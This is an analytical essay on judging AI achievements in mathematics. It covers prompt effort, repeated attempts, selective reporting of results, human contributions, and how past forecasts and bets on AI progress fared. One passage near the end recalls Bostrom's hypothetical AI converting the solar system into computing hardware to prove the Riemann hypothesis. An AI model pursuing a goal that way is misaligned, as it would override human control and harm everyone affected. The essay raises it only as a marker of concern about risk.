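The argument refutes anyone who dismisses a proof merely because its ingredients are old, but it doesn't follow that all recombination is equal. Two systems may both solve 95% of a set of standard problems. If a tester changes the problems so that the usual method no longer works, one system may still solve 70% and the other only 10%. Both recombine what they know, but the first can do so on problems less like the ones it learned from, and testers can measure that difference.

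AInstein tests language models on 1,214 AI research problems taken from papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The models propose solutions and refine them through repeated criticism, without searching for information. They succeeded on more than 70% of the problems, but by a strict standard, they rediscovered the published solution on fewer than 19%. They did well when a problem called for familiar methods and failed when the solution required an analogy from a different field.

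The low rate of rediscovery suggests that the models weren't just repeating the papers, although they may have adapted ideas from other papers. The success rate needs more caution because a language model did the large-scale judging, although an earlier blind study with 20 experts on newer problems had supported the scoring. Also, "success" meant that a proposal addressed the problem, which is easier than making it work in an experiment.

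Abouzaid and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the June round of First Proof. The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results, and none came close to solving Guth's problem. This limit seems to have moved quickly. In August, thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reported results for which there were no published solutions to repeat or find, so the debate about the strongest models is now mostly over how far they can take a method.

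That distance is hard to define. People find a connection between two fields impressive partly because few of them know both, but a model may have read thousands of papers in each, so the same connection may be easier for it to make. Breadth of reading doesn't explain the solution of #1196, though, because specialists in primitive sets already knew the von Mangoldt function and hadn't thought of using it this way. Problems that experts have tried and failed to solve, despite knowing the necessary tools, are therefore especially useful for measuring transfer.

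You can also measure how far a model's idea transfers to other problems. Lichtman, Tao and their co-authors used the method from #1196 to prove another conjecture from 1966, to give a short new proof of the theorem from Lichtman's doctorate, and to settle a revised version of a conjecture that many had seen as unifying the area, so the method is more than an isolated trick. But people supplied some of the main steps in this later work and wrote the final proofs, with help from GPT-5.4 Pro and an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro, so its wider usefulness is not evidence about the model alone.

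## Effort, selection and human help

How well a model does on a hard task depends partly on what people ask it to do, how long they let it work and how many times they let it try. Announcements of success often leave out these details, which makes it hard to know how much of the result to credit to the model.

### The prompt behind the cycle double cover proof

A graph is a network of points joined by lines. In the 1970s several mathematicians independently conjectured that in any graph without a bridge, you can choose a collection of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. A bridge is a line whose removal would split off part of the graph, and no loop can pass along one. In a cube, for example, you can choose the loops around the six faces, because each edge borders exactly two faces.

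OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour, with up to 64 agents working in parallel. In the instructions it released, *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof exists and forbade it to answer that the problem is open. Partial results don't count, and the model must work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. Most agents aren't told which approach is currently favoured, so that they don't all follow it, and other agents look for flaws in every candidate proof.

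Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price similarly found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on Erdős problems when they told it the problems were unsolved. Barreto says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that they learned to mislead the model into treating a problem as easier than it was.

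A tester who gave a model only the conjecture and got back "this is an open problem" would learn very little about whether the model could prove it. But OpenAI published no comparison with the same model and computing budget but a plain prompt, so nobody outside the company can say how much the instructions contributed. OpenAI also hasn't said how many other prompts it tried first.

The prompt also helped by specifying whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, while a mathematician working on an open conjecture has to divide their time between the two. It listed mistakes to check for, such as a closed path that uses the same line twice and so isn't a cycle. Writing that list took some knowledge of graph theory, though nothing in it suggests the idea of the proof.

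Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, calls the proof short and elementary and thinks somebody could have found it in the 1980s. In The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he guesses that a person would have tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and moved on, while the model kept trying small variations. He also traces the main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI's write-up doesn't mention. If he is right, the proof is good evidence that the model can search persistently and check its own work, but weaker evidence that it can find a new strategy.

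### One run or many

Repeating a test can also greatly change the result. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* examined 290 problems from the original FrontierMath benchmark, whose answers are known but hard to guess. The best score on a single run was 29%. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times and counted every problem it solved at least once, the figure rose to 46%.

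| Runs of GPT-5 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

If GPT-5's chance of success had been 29% on every problem, two runs would have solved about half of them and 32 runs practically all. The share solved actually rose much more slowly, which means that the model solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, but the model solved none of them.

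Even that doesn't prove the model couldn't solve those ten problems. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so there is about an 88% chance that 132 attempts would all fail.

Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once across all the model runs it had on file. ChatGPT Agent was the only system to solve 14 of them, probably because no other system could search the web. GPT-5 scored 25% with Epoch AI's usual limit on the amount of text and 29% with ten times that limit.

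The 29% figure is the most relevant one for someone who wants to use a model once, on one problem. The higher figures are more relevant if a verifier can pick out the right answer. A mathematician can use Lean to find the one valid proof among 32 attempts, but 32 different numerical answers are hardly more useful than one if there is no way to check them. The dates also matter, since these were 2025 models.

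### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 32,767 for 15.

In June 2025, Apple researchers used this and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asking reasoning models to write out every move. The models could solve small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

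In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the test was at fault. Writing out tens of thousands of moves can take more text than a model can produce. In a preliminary trial, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so even a perfect system would have failed them.

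ForHackernews, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted the program result and thought it showed the opposite of what the reply claimed, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise and was surely in the models' training data. The commenter compared the trial to letting schoolchildren look up the length of a hypotenuse online and then announcing that they can derive Pythagoras' theorem.

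I think each side is right about a different ability. The models knew the procedure, and the Apple test could not show otherwise. But they couldn't carry it out reliably, and an output limit doesn't explain all of the failures. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only 1,023 moves, which should fit within the limit, and a model that had just been given the procedure only had to follow it.

A model's accuracy can collapse at a certain puzzle size without a sudden loss of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would solve the puzzle with five disks 97% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time and with 15 disks practically never. A patient person working without notes would show a similar pattern. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends on whether the test is meant to measure understanding of the puzzle or the ability to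 work through a thousand steps without a slip. That ability matters less when the model can run its own program.

A tester could study understanding separately by asking for shorter answers. The tester could show the model a random one of the 3^15, or about 14 million, legal arrangements of 15 disks on three pegs and ask for the best next move. The answer would be a few words long, so neither an output limit nor accumulated written mistakes could explain a failure. The standard program would not be enough to find the move, because it starts with all the disks on one peg. Most positions have three legal moves, so the tester would have to ask about a few dozen positions to rule out lucky guesses.

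### Problems tried and problems reported

A company can also make its results look better by choosing which ones to announce. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of its Astra model. It didn't report how many problems the model had tried, so nobody could use it to predict how the model would do on another problem.

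OpenAI's release said that the tokens needed to find solutions "to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, and Scientific American reported it that way. In a blog post about the release, the programmer Simon Willison read it as the cost per problem and remarked that there was no information on how many other problems OpenAI had spent the same amount on without success (Willison, 2026).

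Either way, the figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had solved 9% of the problems it tried, and that a failure cost as much as a success. At $200 per attempt, the ten solutions would have taken about 110 attempts and cost $22,000, or $2,200 per solution.

In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said that a newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, again without giving the number attempted. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model behind the October release had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that the 722 manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results. If each family counts as one problem solved or advanced, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted.

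Google DeepMind had given similar figures for its own work on Erdős problems earlier in the year, according to Quanta Magazine.

| 2026 | Company | Problems tried | Reported results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 new solutions, and 9 found in old papers | 0.6% new |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| August | OpenAI | Not given | 10 results | Unknown |
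| September | OpenAI | Not given | More than 100 solutions | Unknown |
| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372 families | About 9% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different problems and budgets. The 9% is also rough. It includes partial progress, so it is higher than the share of problems the model fully solved. But it may also leave out problems the model solved, because International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only the results it judged significant. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI put on its list, since easier ones would have raised it.

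Most of the results followed one fixed procedure, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, and thezvi reports that the model mostly got a single prompt per problem. This uniformity makes the 9% more like a benchmark score than a collection of demonstrations. The exceptions to the procedure included a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture. These two are among the most striking results in the release, and the three-hour average is a poor guide to the effort behind them.

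The number of successes can also change after an announcement. By the time Techno-Science published *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Even if a few more results fail, the rate will stay close to 9%, and a model that makes headway on that share of research problems from a single prompt is far beyond anything available a year earlier.

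### Who solved the M23 problem

People's contributions are harder to measure. The best-documented case is the M23 problem from Epoch AI's collection, which was to find a polynomial whose Galois group is the Mathieu group M23. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the ways to rearrange its roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For example, the polynomial x² − 2 has the roots √2 and −√2, and you can swap them. M23 contains 10,200,960 of the about 2.6 × 10^22 possible rearrangements of 23 objects.

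By 1989 mathematicians had found polynomials for 25 of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which don't belong to any infinite family. Only M23 remained. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried to solve the M23 case, and that an expert would need three months to a year to do it.

Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, solved the problem using certain curves whose symmetries form M23. These curves come in small collections. The standard method needs a collection with only one member, but the smallest for M23 has seven. Normally you would expect number theory to tie all seven together, so that none could be described with ordinary fractions. Huang and colleagues computed them anyway and found that six were tied together but the seventh was separate, and the seventh gave them the polynomial. They have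 no conceptual explanation for this.

The six authors used several Claude models and ChatGPT to search the literature, write code, check results and proofread. In August, Epoch AI credited the solution to humans. It cited the author who saw no sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, and another who said that people clearly made some of the most important decisions. The October version of the paper credits humans more firmly than either author did. It states that the human team made the key strategic decisions and did the conceptual analysis, and describes AI as a tool that sped up much of the work.

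These statements can all be true. Two people who discuss a problem for weeks may forget who first had an idea but be sure who decided to pursue it. But authors have reasons to remember their own part favourably, just as a company has reasons to emphasise its model's. A dated record of the conversations would be better evidence, because it would show, for instance, whether a person or a model first proposed the collection of seven.

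At the time, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI system had worked completely autonomously, and counted every other solved problem as solved by humans. In September, it replaced that rule with a "human + AI" label. It suggests that anyone who needs a simple division between humans and AI count problems with this label as solved by AI.

The new label describes such cases better, but the suggested division can credit AI with a problem that people and AI solved together, when the old rule credited people for the same work. The label also depends on a guess about whether people would have solved the problem without AI. For a test of AI, it is at least as important to know whether the AI system would have solved it without those people. A tester can sometimes find out by giving the same model the problem without human help or internet access, provided its training data stops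 before the solution appeared.

Smaller kinds of help are easy to overlook. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI used a model that was still in training, and staff sometimes suggested strategies for it to retry. Even if such a suggestion contains no mathematics, it directs the model to ideas that a person thinks are worth more time. The model was also changing from day to day. It solved one problem and then another two days later, so the total combines results from successive versions of the model.

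### Insight or computing power

An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that touches the curve there meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another rational point. You can keep finding points this way forever, and on this curve the first point eventually leads to all the others, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 30 needs 30 starting points, none of which you can reach from the rest.

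Nobody knows whether the rank of an elliptic curve can be arbitrarily large. The record stood at 28 for 18 years, until Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29 in 2024. On 20 August 2026 a curve of rank at least 30 appeared, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits both to an internal Anthropic model, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. By November the record was 32.

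Epoch AI had included the problem hoping that if AI solved it, it would do so through a useful new idea. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that the searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The records therefore look more like the result of a better or larger search than of a new way of thinking about ranks.

The model may still have contributed. In the 20 years that the technique had been available, the record had risen by only one, even though computers had become much faster. It then rose by three in about three months. Claude may have improved the search programs, or Anthropic may simply have paid for more computing than any university could. Running the best older programs with the same budget would be one way to find out. If they also reached 30, computing power would explain the record. If they stayed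 at 29, the explanation would be the improvements to the programs, which other people could examine.

According to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, the prompt was comparatively simple. The text that the magazine prints matches Epoch AI's own statement of the task, which defines the terms and the answer format but gives no advice about methods. People could still have given a lot of help after this short initial prompt. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by AI and now labels it "human + AI".

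For M23, by contrast, the computation that produced the polynomials took 11 hours on one core of an ordinary desktop processor, and the numerical method had been in print since 2014. The 11 hours don't include the team's dead ends, but someone who knew where to look could have run the same computation years earlier, so a shortage of computing power wasn't what had kept the problem open.

Extensive search makes it hard to tell insight from computing power. If Bloom is right about the cycle double cover proof, 64 agents found the unexpected step by trying many variations that a person would have thought pointless. That is as good as insight if the only goal is to prove the conjecture, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will do on a problem with too many variations to try.

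### What a report of a demonstration must state

In September 2026 nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, advised AI companies on how to publish mathematical results. The group is unpaid and independent of the companies, and more than 600 people answered its survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to report the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI's October release included cost estimates and the number of problems tried, but not the prompts or the name of the model.

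For tests of any kind, including games and programming tasks, a complete report would state:

1. **The task and the claim.** Give the exact wording, what a success is supposed to show, and who chose the task. Say whether they chose it before or after the model succeeded.
2. **The model.** Give its name, version and training cutoff, and say whether it changed during the test.
3. **The prompt.** Print all of it, including any hint that a solution exists, and say how many other prompts people tried.
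4. **The scaffold.** List the tools, the number of agents and any access to the web or to a library of papers.
5. **The attempts.** Give the number of attempts at this task, the number of comparable tasks that the model failed, and the way in which somebody selected them all.
6. **The time and cost.** Include the failed attempts, and give the computing used for searching separately from the cost of running the model.
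7. **The human help.** Describe every suggestion, correction and choice between drafts, preferably with a dated transcript. Say who wrote the final version.
8. **The checking.** Say who or what checked the answer, and which parts nobody has checked yet.
9. **The earlier work.** Cite the papers whose ideas appear in the solution, even if the model seems to have found those ideas independently.
10. **The original output.** Publish what the model produced before anyone tidied it up.

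## How earlier challenges turned out

On 30 March 2016, two weeks after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, Grace (2016) published her request for tasks that AI couldn't do yet. She wanted to ask AI researchers about the tasks in a survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI progress. She wrote that beating a top Go player would have been a good example until recently.

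Her starting list had 13 tasks, including assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, beating the best StarCraft players with a human-like limit on moves per second, and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school students. The hardest was probably to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" that journals would publish.

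The survey went out later that year, and 352 machine-learning researchers answered it. The table compares three of their median forecasts with what happened. It also includes a forecast from late 2021 by users of the prediction site Metaculus.

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay that would get a good grade | 2026 (survey) | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
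| Win gold at the IMO | 2039 (Metaculus) | July 2025 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 (survey) | No known case |
| Think of and prove theorems worthy of a top journal | About 2059 (survey) | In 2026 AI systems proved such theorems, but people had posed most of them |

The researchers' forecast for essays was off by only a few years, but their forecast for research mathematics now looks several decades too late. On a strict reading, the mathematics task is still open because the system must also think of the theorems. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Between those two surveys, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

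### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and bet that at most one would happen by a set date. Two people took the other side. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 with a deadline of the start of 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 with a deadline of the start of 2030.

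The middle column below gives Barnett's own later criticism of each item.

| Event | Barnett in hindsight | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing gets 25%, and scores were already rising fast | GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but errors in the answer key make "every subject" hard to confirm |
| A training run of over 10^30 operations or on $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would have got there | Probably met on cost |
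| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | Probably met |
| Gold at the IMO | Others had exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | Probably a good choice | No known case |
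| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles isn't very far | No known case |

Barnett's doubts began within months, when a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH. He then read the problems for the first time. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions of how hard they were and on an earlier best score of 6.9%, by a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett didn't think he had strictly lost yet, but he expected to and didn't want to win on a technicality. He would have lost anyway, because MATH and the Olympiad were enough to settle the 2026 bet. Helm-Burger accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out better than he expected.

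Only two people took the bet, but that is weak evidence of how many believed in short timelines. Helm-Burger could expect to profit only if he was more than 75% sure of winning, and Tomás B. only if he was more than 50% sure. The LessWrong writer had claimed a 30% chance of something more extreme, and so could consistently have turned down both bets. Other readers pointed out that money would be worth little to the winners if they were right about the danger.

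### Two forecasts about the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of AI, have long disagreed about whether AI progress will be smooth or come in jumps. In late 2021 Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions, so that they wouldn't both claim five years later that events had supported them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance. Christiano first gave it less than 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten past exams and finding that several were easier for a machine than he had remembered.

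AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours his forecast, but only by a factor of two. Both men had thought it unlikely. Christiano had worked out beforehand that such questions would be slow to show whose forecasts were better. If he gave 4% and Yudkowsky gave 12% to each of eight events, and none of them happened, the results would favour Christiano by a factor of only about two.

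Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but he committed to a rule instead. He would count problem 6 as the hardest, unless problem 3 was about combinatorics and problem 6 about algebra, in which case he would count problem 3.

The rule made a difference in 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 was the one that counted under the rule, and AlphaProof failed it. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that the gold-standard systems all failed problem 6 in 2025. Christiano's event therefore never happened, even though an AI system had solved the problem that people found hardest in 2024. Several systems got a perfect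 score of 42 in July 2026, but the 2025 exam was the last that counted.

### Gary Marcus's ten tasks

The bet between Marcus and Brundage runs until the end of 2027, and the judges may take months after that to decide. There seems to be no official score so far. The table gives the public evidence as of late 2026.

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, and answer questions about it | No known test under the bet's conditions |
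| Do the same for a new novel | No known test under the bet's conditions |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | No known test under the bet's conditions |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Strong on the small games of ARC-AGI-3, less clear for large commercial games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No known test under the bet's conditions |
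| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unsettled, because "reliably" and "bug-free" are hard to establish |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No known case |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No known case |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Strong candidates in mathematics, but disputes about human help |
| Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably close |

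To win, Brundage needs AI to pass eight of the ten tasks. If it fails at both books and screenplays, it must pass the other eight, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. The tenth task, on mathematical proofs, became easier after Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The proofs may now rely only on results already in a formal library or a short step from it, but the system must succeed on all 20 papers.

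Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Both will donate their stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in early 2025, before most of the progress described here. Marcus also predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

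### Three challenges from the forums

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong that language models had "never done anything important". He said they hadn't proved a theorem anyone cared about or written anything people would want to read in ten years, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". That April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by METR, remarked that models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, hadn't made a single discovery. RAND reports that in the same month OpenAI's president said top scientists credited the company's new models with good and useful novel ideas.

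When Demski asked for counterexamples, Wyeth gave a standard anyone could check. Proving any open conjecture would count, unless someone had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. One reader suggested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that had found a record-sized set of points with no three in a line. Wyeth replied that its makers had specially trained the model and used it as one part of a larger program, and that they couldn't just keep running the system to get more theorems.

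GPT-5.4 Pro met his standard about a year later, when it settled the hypergraph conjecture. OpenAI's October release also addressed his complaint about FunSearch, because a single model had worked through thousands of problems. AI had also begun to solve problems from mathematicians' older lists. By August, METR had counted three from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, including the Jacobian conjecture.

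Wyeth started to change his mind in late 2025, though he still saw no very convincing original insights from language models. In 2026 he conceded a separate bet on AI progress after Claude Opus 4.6 did better than he expected, and said that very short timelines were now more likely than not. Whether anyone will want to read what the models of early 2025 wrote can't be settled until 2035.

Thane Ruthenis proposed a more elaborate test on LessWrong around the end of 2023. An AI system runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software. It has to notice the problem instead of inventing a false solution, work out new theory, divide the work into smaller problems, and build new concepts on top of one another. The finished software must work about as well as a human programmer's and must depend on the new mathematics. Ruthenis wanted this to happen often, in most fields and without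 much preparation by people.

AI systems can now do several parts of this separately, but there seems to be no public record of one doing all of it, let alone routinely. The test is also hard to judge. Ruthenis worried that someone might count applying an existing theory in a different field as new mathematics, and GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem #1196 can fairly be described that way. Another participant objected that very few living people could pass without help, so a failure wouldn't show much about general intelligence. Ruthenis agreed that the bar was high, but said he couldn't find a lower one that would test his view.

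Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 2023 challenge was for a model to produce new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a comparable rate, in a field that needed them. He said he would then think dangerous AI was much closer. Another participant proposed a measurable version, a prediction that no AI-made concept would catch on in any existing field within three years. Catching on might mean that a tenth of the field used the concept or that a paper about it was widely cited. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed with this version.

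Those three years ended in mid-2026, apparently without a clear example. The method that grew out of #1196 came closest, but its central formula was old.

A stronger candidate came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

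Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains a new concept in Benson-Tilsen's sense. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, and two groups of Lean experts confirmed it within a day, but understanding it will take much longer. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). The new proof initially struck him as completely different.

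Even a new concept from an AI might not satisfy Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later debate with Demski, he distinguishes having an idea for yourself from copying it. A child who works out what a chair is has had the idea for herself, although it's old. He wants to know whether AI systems can get ideas this way, and a list of their results can't fully answer that.

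### Why so many forecasts missed

Some people proposed tasks that they thought only a generally intelligent system could do, and specialised systems later did them. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

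The same thing happened with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. One of Grace's readers proposed it in 2016 as a test of whether an AI system could model other minds. In 2022 Meta's Cicero placed in the top tenth of regular players in an online league, but Meta had built it for that one game.

Tasks that make good challenges may be especially easy for AI. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* argued in December 2025 that AI will beat people at any task whose success criteria are clear enough. Developers can use clear criteria to train a system by reward, and two people need them to settle a bet. A list of bets therefore probably makes AI look more capable overall than it is.

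AI also did many tasks sooner than people expected. Yudkowsky recalls asking a group of AI experts for the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. They went quiet, and then one suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, which are questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The expert was right, but AI did it the year after the two years ended.

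More recent forecasts have done better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes for Planned Obsolescence, made ten predictions for the year in five areas. In each area, she gave one task an 80% chance and a harder one a 20% chance. Her results as of 13 August were:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2: not met |
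| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not met |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably met | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO: met | Write a paper for a top journal: met in spirit |

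Her probabilities add up to about five of the ten happening by the end of the year, and roughly four had happened by mid-August. She was a little too cautious overall, most clearly in mathematics. Even there she had some doubt, because readers told her that AI agents could prove publishable results but couldn't yet explain them well enough in a paper.

Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following September. The page also lists a prediction, marked false, that a small company would have AGI by the end of 2025. The forecaster had defined AGI as AI that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he himself could, and had offered to bet up to $100,000.

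Finally, AI has passed tasks without the wider effects people associated with them. Grace had wanted some tasks that would accompany large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers. An Olympiad medal has no such direct link to the economy. In January 2026 one team reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial expense. METR found it somewhat puzzling that such results hadn't sped up progress on the seven long-running measures of optimisation it was tracking in August. Companies may be keeping such discoveries secret, or a handful of records may have little effect on a whole field.

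The Riemann hypothesis raises the same question on a larger scale. Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, had imagined an AI system that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. Understanding AI suggests that Yudkowsky may be right to be alarmed, but that the ability to prove such things may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof was only two weeks old in early December, so the lack of wider effects doesn't yet support either view.

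### The charge of moving the goalposts

Sceptics often name a task that AI can't do, and when AI does it, they say the task never required much intelligence and name another. Their critics call this moving the goalposts.

When an AI passes a test, people can learn something about the test. From Deep Blue, they learned that fast search was enough for world-class chess. Barnett made a similar point when defending new benchmarks, and he hoped each one would come a little closer to what people mean by general intelligence.

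Benson-Tilsen explains why he finds it frustrating to name a specific task. Suppose he says that AI systems can't learn as much as they do now from far less data. Someone might train a small model on the internal workings of a large one, which had already learned from all the data, and claim to have met his criterion. He would reply that this misses the point, since they could as easily have copied the large model and claimed to have used no data, and they would then accuse him of changing his criterion after the fact.

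His complaint is fair, but this defence should become less convincing each time he uses it. Finding one task easier than expected teaches him about that task, but Barnett thought in hindsight that he had misjudged six of his seven, which is better evidence about his judgement of difficulty than about any one task. He should therefore expect the next task that looks hard to him to be easier than it looks. One reader made roughly this argument and told him to shorten his forecasts a great deal.

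Barnett did shorten his timelines. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, and it stayed that late because he still expected regulation, wars and other obstacles to cause long delays. It's hard to accuse him of moving the goalposts, since he paid the bet on its original terms and publicly explained what was wrong with them.

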